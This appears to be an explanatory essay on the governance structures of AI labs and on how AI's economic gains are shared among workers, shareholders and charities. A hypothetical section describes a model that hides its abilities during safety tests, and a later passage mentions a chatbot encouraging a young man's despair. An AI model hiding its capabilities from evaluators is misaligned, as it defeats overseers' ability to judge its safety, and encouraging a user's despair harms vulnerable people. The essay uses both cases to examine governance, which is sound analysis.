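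However, a founder can become rich without breaking a promise, and the 2019 terms openly allowed this. Altman led all of these changes, but a desire for shares does not easily explain his role, because he has denied reports that he would receive 7% of the company. Critics also have a stronger case about the profit caps than about control, since the nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors.

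Neither side can show what would have happened if OpenAI had remained a charity. Its researchers might have left for Google, which could then have built the leading models with even less outside scrutiny. Or the whole industry might have moved more slowly, because ChatGPT's launch set off much of the race that OpenAI now cites as its reason for needing more money. No one can know how much governments or other philanthropists would have given to a lab with no shareholders that was visibly running out of computing power.

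The size of the Foundation's shareholding can't settle the argument, because the two sides measure different things. The charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI goes well for everyone, and $192 billion could pay for a huge amount of medical research without making the most powerful AI systems any safer. The critics' argument has a similar weakness, because an OpenAI that stayed small might have followed its certificate exactly and had no influence over the company that built AGI instead.

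## Legal structures meant to protect the mission

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors may put the mission ahead of profit. But shareholders normally elect the directors of such a corporation and can choose people who won't. Both companies therefore gave power over the board to parties other than their outside investors, namely a trust and the founders at Anthropic and a nonprofit at OpenAI.

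### What Delaware's law asks of a PBC

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. The law does not rank the three. If releasing a model would earn shareholders $3 billion but create a small chance of serious harm to the public, the directors could approve or refuse the release, and either decision could meet this requirement.

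A court will accept the decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict. Each of Anthropic's co-founders held about $20 billion of stock at the IPO price, so a delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost a founder on the board about $2 billion on paper. A court would normally still trust that founder to weigh the loss fairly against the public's safety.

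A public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the goals and the measures, and it does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it. A lab could report how many safety papers its researchers wrote and leave out how many tests they skipped.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's IPO price, 2% of the shares would have cost $30 billion, but the $2 million threshold came to about 24,000 shares. A charity with $2 million to invest could therefore buy enough shares to sue. It would then have to persuade a judge that no sensible director could have struck the balance as Anthropic's did. Even if the charity won, the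 directors would probably not have to pay damages, because Delaware lets companies shield directors from that liability.

The directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because those people would benefit from its public purpose. Members of the public therefore can't sue them for neglecting the mission. A family can still sue a lab for injuring a relative, as several have sued OpenAI.

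A PBC can also become an ordinary corporation if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds. Ordinary corporations can become PBCs too. Ortutay notes that the software company Veeva Systems, which went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, became a PBC in 2021.

### What Twitter's board could have refused

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status might matter in a takeover bid like Elon Musk's for Twitter in 2022. He offered $54.20 a share, about 38% more than the price before he disclosed his stake. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill to slow him down, but accepted the offer less than two weeks after he made it.

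Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum. He said this was because the price was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

Delaware's courts let directors reject a generous bid, but only for a reason that concerns shareholders. In 2011, a court allowed Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, to keep blocking an offer that its board considered too low. A year earlier, the same court had struck down a poison pill at Craigslist, whose founder wanted to protect the site's community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder. Twitter's directors could therefore have refused Musk's offer because the price was too low, but they could not have refused an excellent price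 because he would be bad for public debate.

If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have given the second reason. They would still have been free to sell the company, and many boards would have done so. Shareholders who stood to gain nearly $15 a share could also have replaced directors who refused to sell.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no money at stake would choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four current trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads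 a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They act through a single "Class T" share, which pays no dividends and which they can't sell. Before the IPO, this share elected four of the seven directors, according to a post on the forum LessWrong by loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic's share filing still says that the Trust "generally" elects a majority, but Ortutay explains that the fourth seat now comes with a condition:

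- The Trust elects three directors by itself.
- Shareholders elect another three, and the founders cast 50.1% of the votes.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Companies listed on Nasdaq must normally fill this committee with independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The exemption allows a founder to help decide who gets the seat that the Trust needs for a majority.

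The founders' 50.1% comes from another single share, "Class F", which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve this arrangement. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic can issue unlimited new stock without reducing the founders' votes. The founders could also give away almost all their wealth and still outvote every other shareholder.

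If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Unlike the Trust's share, which has no expiry date, the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, so investors could not replace all of the directors at one meeting.

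Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest business partners, have less formal power over the company than one might expect from the size of their investments, because most of their shares carry no votes. Those shares become voting shares if sold to an unrelated buyer. Both companies can still put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers of computing power.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that pays nothing and carries votes only on certain matters, which gives them some say over whether the Trust keeps its power. But most of them also own ordinary shares, so unlike the trustees, they could lose money from a decision that puts the mission first.

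In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the company itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce its terms in court. The public could not enforce them. The Trust's detailed rules were still secret a month before the IPO, when the Wall Street Journal complained about them in an article also published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). As loops points out in the post, a second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might have bound the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. If so, the Trust may never have been as free to choose four directors as it seemed.

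### OpenAI's Foundation and the two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint every director of OpenAI's business and remove any of them at any time. It keeps this power even as sales of new stock reduce its percentage ownership.

The most important condition that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained during the restructuring is that, on safety and security matters, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware's PBC law requires. It comes closest to the "priority" reading of compatibility, in which the mission takes precedence whenever it conflicts with profit.

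A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings and see its safety information. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance and promised California that it would stay in the state.

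The attorneys general can enforce these commitments and the Foundation's duties as a charity. Unlike the shareholders who can sue a PBC, they represent the public and don't need to own stock. But they are elected politicians with limited staff and many other cases. A future attorney general might see little reason to fight one of the state's biggest employers over a safety test that few voters have heard of.

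The other weakness is that the Foundation and the business have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Even with that change, most of the Foundation's directors supervise a board on which they also sit.

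The Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. If a safety decision lowered OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 5%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $9.6 billion, which it could otherwise have spent on medical research or other good causes. Anthropic's trustees have no such shareholding.

### Alphabet and xAI

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has no legal duty to pursue the lab's mission. Its shareholders elect its directors, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes through special shares. When Google went public in 2004, it told investors about its motto, "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding.

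After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over the lab's most powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. Alphabet's executives can therefore change DeepMind's mission without approval from a trust, a foundation or a court.

xAI shows how easily a company can give up PBC status. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It dropped that status by May 2024, while his first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still under way. It made no public announcement, and the American news channel CNBC reported the change more than a year later. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls.

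| | Who chooses the directors | How directors treat safety | Who can enforce this | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust chooses three, shareholders (mainly the founders) three, and the Trust and a board committee agree on one | Must balance it with profit | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock | Founders and employees can overrule the Trust |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Must consider only the mission | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | The Foundation gives up control, after notice to the attorneys general |
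| Alphabet | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders | May protect it if that plausibly helps shareholders in the long run | Shareholders, but courts rarely intervene | Nothing to end |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Same as Alphabet | Same as Alphabet | PBC status ended in 2024 |

### A profitable model and a six-month delay

Suppose a lab has finished a model that would bring in an extra $570 million a month. The safety staff find signs that the model hides some of its abilities during tests. They want six months to investigate, which would cost about $3.4 billion in revenue.

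Any of the four companies can delay the model's release if its chief executive agrees. Alphabet's managers could argue that a scandal would cost shareholders more than the delay, and a court would almost certainly accept this. The legal structures matter when the chief executive wants to release the model anyway.

Anthropic's trustees could not order a delay. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. The safety staff would need to persuade the board, perhaps through its safety and risk committee. If the Trust's three directors wanted to wait and the three shareholder-elected directors did not, the seventh director would decide. The trustees could not replace that director during the dispute unless the nominating committee agreed. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees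 who disagree with the board must go to the trouble of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

Suppose Anthropic's founders want the delay and its investors object. The investors can't win a vote against the founders, and PBC law protects the directors if the investors sue. Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious founders from investor pressure, but it gives the public much less protection if the founders themselves are impatient.

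OpenAI's safety staff would have a stronger formal route, because the Safety and Security Committee could itself stop the release. The company's directors could not lawfully argue that $3.4 billion was too much to lose, but they could argue that the risk was small, or that the mission would suffer if a less careful rival got ahead. Someone who wanted the money could make either argument without mentioning it. Committee members would also remember November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and almost all the staff threatened to leave.

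At Alphabet, safety staff could appeal to senior executives and then to the board, but neither would have to put the mission first. At xAI, safety staff would have to convince Musk. If they failed, they could resign or report the danger to the authorities.

California's SB 53 gives staff at all four companies some protection if they report a catastrophic risk. It also lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety policy. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.03% of the revenue that the delay would cost, so a lab that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than delay.

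### Evidence that structure makes little difference

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute is a useful test because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have very different legal forms. If legal structure strongly affected conduct, the three should respond differently to the same commercial pressure. Lévesque concludes that all three respond alike, settling conflicts in favour of financial interest.

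The record supports the claim that a lab's legal structure alone does not make it keep its promises. Three companies with different structures each weakened a safety promise when competition increased: Google removed weapons from its list of forbidden uses, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival did, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with a trust when it refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but Google had neither structure when it gave up a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. The beliefs of founders and staff may explain both refusals better than corporate law does.

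Lévesque makes the bold claim that the labs resolve "any" tension in favour of money. A single clear exception would refute this, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is probably one, since the company kept to its position after the government began to punish it. Lévesque could reply that the contract was small and that the publicity brought in customers. But if she treats every sacrifice that later benefits a company as self-interest, hardly any conduct could count as evidence against her claim.

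Lévesque is also more cautious in her introduction, where she says it is unclear whether any of the labs has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so would hurt the company. The financial figures she cites there, such as Anthropic's operating loss and OpenAI's heavy spending, show that the labs need money, but not what a lab did when money and the mission conflicted.

The study also compares only three companies, and they differ in age, leadership and customers as well as legal form, so nobody can isolate the effect of the form. A structure may work by discouraging executives from proposing something, which would leave no public conflict to study. The study appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, so it could not test how the founders' share and the Trust would work once the company had public shareholders.

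The announcement of Lévesque (2026) in *Coming Soon* says that structures meant to balance profit with wider responsibilities "cannot withstand financial pressure", and that looming IPOs make this worse. The Trust's position at Anthropic did weaken at the time of the IPO, because the seventh director now needs a committee's consent. But the change gave more power to the founders rather than the new investors, so whether it helps profit or the mission depends on what the founders want.

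### Weiss on the limits of "aligned structuring"

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide control and profits so that the public interest comes first. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* explains why such arrangements might fail even if everyone involved is sincere. The article's main examples are OpenAI's old capped-profit company and Anthropic's trust.

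Weiss argues that formal control is only part of the power over a start-up. Investors, large technology companies and founders can also influence it through the money, computing power and knowledge it needs. Suppose a trust wants to block a release, and the lab's main cloud supplier says it will offer its best chips to a rival if the trust does so. Trustees who care only about the public might still give in because they believe the public would be worse off if the lab collapsed.

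Independent directors may also lack the knowledge to judge safety. A lab can release a dangerous model because its managers put profit first or because they failed to notice the danger. Directors with no shares are less likely to put profit first, but they may be more likely to miss a danger, since they depend on insiders for information. Bernanke is an expert on financial crises, but that won't necessarily help him interpret a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities.

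Weiss is equally doubtful about profit caps. A cap on returns does little to restrain a technology company that invested mainly to get early access to a lab's models or to sell the lab computing power. A cap can also make investors less willing to pay for safety. Suppose an investor has almost reached the cap, and a costly safety programme would lower the company's value this year but might double it in five years. The investor would share the loss and get almost none of the gain. Caps can therefore discourage both reckless gambles, as OpenAI's original cap could have done, and careful long-term investment.

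Weiss argues that public benefit corporation status adds less than people assume, because directors of ordinary Delaware corporations already have wide freedom to spend money on safety. They only need a plausible argument that the spending will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely question such arguments. Investors in Silicon Valley start-ups also seldom sue directors, because founders would avoid investors with a reputation for suing.

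That last point applies less to Anthropic now that it is public. Many investors who buy shares on Nasdaq will never need a founder's goodwill, so directors have more reason to fear lawsuits, and the legal protection of a PBC becomes more useful. The protection matters most when directors can't honestly say a precaution will pay off. Any company can easily defend spending $100 million to avoid a lawsuit, but giving up $3.4 billion to protect people who could never sue is much easier to defend at a PBC.

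Weiss's final objection is that unusual structures may deter investors and talented staff, so that useful innovations are lost or left to less careful companies. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own structure in 2024. Yet Anthropic has since held the largest IPO in history with a trust, a founders' share and PBC status in place. A highly successful lab can evidently raise money on unusual terms, though an unknown start-up might not be able to.

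Weiss advises policymakers to look at who holds power in each company before they rely on its legal form or fight to preserve it, but does not conclude that these structures are useless. By that test, OpenAI's safety committee deserves more attention than the label "public benefit corporation", and people should ask who appoints its members, what information they receive and whether the staff would obey them.

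### What investors complain about

Ortutay notes that shareholders generally dislike the PBC form because it shifts power from them to the board. Anthropic's shareholders have even less power than usual. The filing warns that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

When people who care about a mission control a company, investors face two risks. The directors may deliberately give up profit, as they would in the six-month delay. They may also run the company badly and blame the mission. If Anthropic missed its sales target by $3.4 billion and said it had held back a model for safety, outside shareholders would struggle to tell whether the model had been dangerous or just late. At most companies, shareholders with such doubts could at least vote against the directors.

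Uncertainty about control can also affect what investors will pay. Before Anthropic published its filing, PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data on private businesses, gave Anthropic's governance 8 out of 10 but said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5. Among other things, PitchBook did not know whether the founders would get extra votes or whether the Trust would keep its status. The filing resolved both questions, and investors still paid more than the price range Anthropic had first proposed.

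Past results suggest that investors may worry too much about founders' control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can most easily demand shares with extra votes when investors are desperate to buy, so the extra votes may be a sign of a promising company rather than a cause of its success. Most of those founders were also trying to make their shareholders rich, so their record is weak evidence of what happens when the people in control have promised to put another goal first.

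## How the gains are divided among workers, owners and the public

Even if a lab put safety first in every decision, its AI could still leave many people poorer by changing what they earn and what their savings are worth. The same person can gain from AI as a user, lose as a worker, and gain or lose as a shareholder.

### One household's account

Suppose a couple in Ohio, Rosa and Paul, have $40,000 of retirement savings in funds that own shares in hundreds of companies. Rosa is a freelance translator, Paul is an electrician, and both use free chatbots. In one year, Rosa loses $6,000 of work to AI, while investors' enthusiasm for AI raises the value of the couple's savings by 3%, or $1,200. As users, Rosa and Paul also each get about $138 of consumer surplus, the median annual figure in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' March 2026 survey.

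| Role | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Users | +$276 |
| Workers | −$6,000 |
| Shareholders | +$1,200 |
| Total | −$4,524 |

A small change to the example can reverse the result. If Paul earns an extra $5,000 because companies building data centres need electricians, the couple end the year $476 ahead. If they get the survey's mean surplus instead of its median, their gain as users is $2,988.

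The total also leaves out timing. Rosa needs the $6,000 for this year's bills, but the couple can't easily spend the $1,200 until they retire, and it will vanish if share prices fall back. Rosa may lose the same work again next year, but the funds will gain another 3% only if investors become even more enthusiastic.

A neighbour with $2 million in the same funds gains $60,000 from the 3% rise, which would make up for a large loss of wages. So AI could raise the country's total income and share prices while leaving behind most people who depend on their wages. Whether that is happening depends on how AI is affecting pay and hiring, and on who owns the shares.

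### Pay, productivity and the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. In the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, fell to 49.6%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

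Workers can get a smaller share and still earn more. Over the year to the third quarter, average hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.4%. Much of the difference seems to have gone to owners, since profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%.

AI can't explain most of the long decline in the labour share, because much of it came before ChatGPT existed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, among other causes. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, from 53.7% at the start of 2026, but the national figures don't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

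It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to productivity growth. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. If growth stays that fast for a year or two, AI will be a much more plausible explanation.

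To measure AI's effect on pay, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) compared Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, but they found no effect on users' earnings or hours by the end of 2024.

A worker who saves an hour doesn't automatically earn more. Wages rise when employers have to compete for workers who have become more productive, but if every applicant can use the same chatbot, employers have little reason to offer any of them more. The Danish workers had much weaker models than today's, and many had their pay set by union agreements that change slowly.

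### The missing white-collar jobs

AI may be affecting hiring more than pay. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not layoffs.

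The number of missing jobs is the difference between a projected 33.4 million jobs and the actual total of about 31.9 million, so it depends heavily on the projection. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than projected after 2019 even without AI, the gap would shrink to roughly 350,000. The decline of 700,000 doesn't depend on a projection, so it is firmer evidence that something has changed.

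The researchers say that AI may not fully explain the gap, and also mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Interest rates alone are a poor explanation, because they should have hurt construction and other manual work too. The end of the hiring boom is a better one, since a software company that took on too many people in 2021 might hire hardly anyone for years, even without AI. The timing also counts against AI as the cause of the early losses, because few companies could have replaced staff with the models of April 2023.

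The study's data on job advertisements are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. If that average were 20%, for example, the share would have been between 18.4% and 19.4%. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. The difference is small, but it is in the industries where one would expect AI to replace junior staff first.

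*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found a larger effect in US payroll records. Its first version, from August 2025, reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole company at once, which removes some of the effect of interest rates. But a company that hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic might cut back on them and keep its accountants, so overhiring could still explain part of the result. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) treats this as the main alternative explanation to AI.

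These studies give good reason to think AI has made it harder for some young people to start an office career. They don't show how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are missing because of AI, and they can't measure how many jobs exist because AI made some other business possible.

Lower-paid workers, rather than young office workers, may bear most of the losses later. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the US economy will create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it estimates that about 11 million people (range 6 million to 16 million) in shrinking occupations may need to move to a different one. More than 70% of the shrinking jobs, such as those in office support and retail, could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, while about 60% of the growing ones could be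 in the two highest-paid fifths. Only about one in seven of the people who need to move could do so with little or no retraining. Because retraining takes time, many of the others could be worse off for years even if the economy has plenty of jobs.

### Who owns the shares

Workers who lose income to AI could make up for it if they owned enough of the companies that gain, but few do. The top 10% of Americans own 88% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*). The top 1% hold 32.5% of all household wealth, while the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

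If AI raised the value of those shares by $1 trillion, the top tenth of households would gain about $66,000 each on average, and the rest about $1,000 each. Individual owners can gain far more. Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026).

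Retirement accounts spread share ownership more widely. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58% of families owned shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, but only 21% owned any directly. Anyone whose pension is in a fund that tracks the US stock market owns a tiny part of Google DeepMind, because such funds hold shares in Alphabet, its parent company.

Most savers could not own Anthropic in this way until its IPO in November 2026, when it was valued at about $1.5 trillion, up from $380 billion in February. Before the IPO, US rules largely limited direct purchases to institutions and wealthy people. Those institutions included pension funds such as the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invested in 2025. But its members' pensions follow a formula, so a good investment mostly makes the plan safer or cheaper to run and doesn't give each retired teacher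 a windfall.

Small investors who received IPO shares at the offering price were ahead by the end of the first day, but those who bought when trading opened had lost almost 13%.

Pension savers will come to own shares in Anthropic as funds add it. Funds that track the whole US market usually add a large newly listed company within weeks. The S&P 500, which many retirement funds follow, has traditionally required a year of trading and a profit over the latest four quarters. A company with a headline loss of $104 billion could therefore wait some time to join. Each saver's stake will be small. If Anthropic made up 1% of Rosa and Paul's $40,000, the couple would gain $400 from a doubling of its share price.

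### Whom the public expects to benefit

Most Americans do not expect to benefit personally from AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Among the public, 24% thought AI would benefit them and 43% thought it would harm them, while 76% of the experts expected to benefit. Nearly two-thirds of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a year later, 71% of Americans said they worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

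The experts may be better at judging the technology, but many of them earn their living from it. Their expectation that AI will benefit them is probably correct, but it is little evidence that AI will benefit anyone else. The public's answers aren't a reliable forecast either, because many people had barely used AI in 2024, and someone who fears for her job may overlook what she gains from better medicine or cheaper services.

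People's expectations matter to investors because voters who think they are losing out can elect politicians who will tax or restrict the labs. A lab therefore has some commercial reason to share its gains before anyone forces it to.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation holds the largest sum that any lab has set aside for the public. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) values its holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more stock. This makes the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

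The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of what it owned at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation began the year with only $14 million and received its new shareholding in October. Giving has since sped up. In the eight months to early December 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same New York Times story.

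At that pace, the Foundation would approve about $1.5 billion a year, slightly less than 1% of its assets. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no deadline. At $1.5 billion a year, spending that much would take almost 17 years.

US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation has a different legal status, so the rule does not apply to it. If it paid out 5% of its $167 billion holding, it would give away about $8.4 billion a year. That would be one of the largest charitable budgets in history, but only roughly $1 a year for each person on Earth. The holding is therefore far too small to pay everyone a meaningful share of the gains from AI, or to make up for widespread job losses.

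A sum of $8.4 billion a year could do much more for a smaller group. Split among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, it would give each about $10. As $1,000 grants, it would reach 8.4 million families. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the best malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000. The Foundation could not save the 1.7 million lives a year that this price implies, because malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year and the last cases would cost far more to prevent. But saving even a tenth as many, about 170,000 people a year, would be an enormous achievement.

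Spending 5% a year would probably mean selling shares, since OpenAI pays no dividends. Selling would be easier after a stock market listing, and the Foundation would keep its right to appoint OpenAI's directors, which does not depend on how much stock it owns. The Foundation's board can wait for now. That makes sense if the shares will be worth much more later or if the staff need time to find good projects, but it is a mistake if OpenAI's value collapses or if people need the most help during the next few years, while AI is changing their jobs.

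### A charity that gains when the share price rises

Because the Foundation's money comes from its OpenAI shares, it can gain from decisions that hurt ordinary people. Suppose OpenAI raises its prices and makes an extra $10 billion in profit from its users. The Foundation now owns about 22.5% of the company, so its share would be about $2.25 billion. If it gave all of it back to the users, they would still be about $7.75 billion worse off.

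The best reply is that the Foundation can give the money to people in greatest need instead of returning it to users. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar matters 20 times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income. Giving the Foundation's $2.25 billion to people that much poorer than the average user would then do as much good as giving $45 billion to users, who lost only $10 billion. On this estimate, a price rise that looks like exploitation could still make the world better off.

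The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the grants go to very poor people. The Foundation's stated priorities are disease research and reducing the downsides of AI. Research could eventually help far more people than cash would, including the poor, or it could produce drugs that few poor people can afford. The price rise would also be a wasteful way to help the poor, since other shareholders would keep more than three-quarters of the money.

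The reply also works poorly for harm that money can't repair. A grant to a malaria charity does nothing for a family whose son died after a chatbot encouraged his despair, and no grant could make up for a catastrophe that killed millions. Hart and Zingales made the same objection to Friedman's advice that shareholders should take the profit and donate it.

The Foundation could weaken the conflict by gradually selling its OpenAI shares and buying a wide range of other investments, as other large foundations do. Its grants would then depend less on one company, and its directors would lose less from a decision to delay a product. But it would give up part of the gain if OpenAI succeeded beyond expectations, which is when the public might most need a share.

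### Anthropic's pledges

As Ortutay reports, Anthropic has promised its public benefit fund at least 5% of the company's shares, and the founders plan to give away 80% of their wealth. At the IPO price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion.

The two pledges take money from different people. If Anthropic issues new shares for the fund, every shareholder's stake will shrink slightly, so outside investors help to pay. They knew this before the IPO and bought the stock anyway, which suggests that investors will accept a gift of 5% if they expect the other 95% to grow. The founders' pledge costs other shareholders nothing and would still leave each founder with about $4 billion at the IPO price.

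The founders' pledge would also be hard to enforce. A charity that has been promised a specific sum can sometimes sue for it, but a promise to give to good causes in general has no recipient who could go to court. The Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away at least half their wealth, gives some reason to doubt that the founders would keep their word. The Institute for Policy Studies, which favours higher taxes on the rich, reported in 2025 that 32 of the 57 Americans who signed in 2010 were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had grown several times over. Most of them may still give the money away before they die or in their wills, but that would be too late for people who needed help earlier.

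Anthropic's founders could give much faster, because they can sell their shares once any post-IPO restrictions expire. An American donor can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, but no law sets a deadline for the fund to pass the money on. An announcement that the founders had "donated" $20 billion could therefore be true whether charities had received all of the money or none of it.

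Even if the founders give every dollar they have promised, seven people will choose the causes. They may choose better than a government would, and philanthropists can support research or foreign aid that voters neglect. But an office worker who has lost her job has no right to any of the money, and can't vote against the people who decide.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a contract, before they become rich, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause measures profits relative to world economic output, so a company that is successful by ordinary standards would owe nothing.

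Suppose a lab promises 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the payments would look like this:

| Yearly profit | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion |
| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion |

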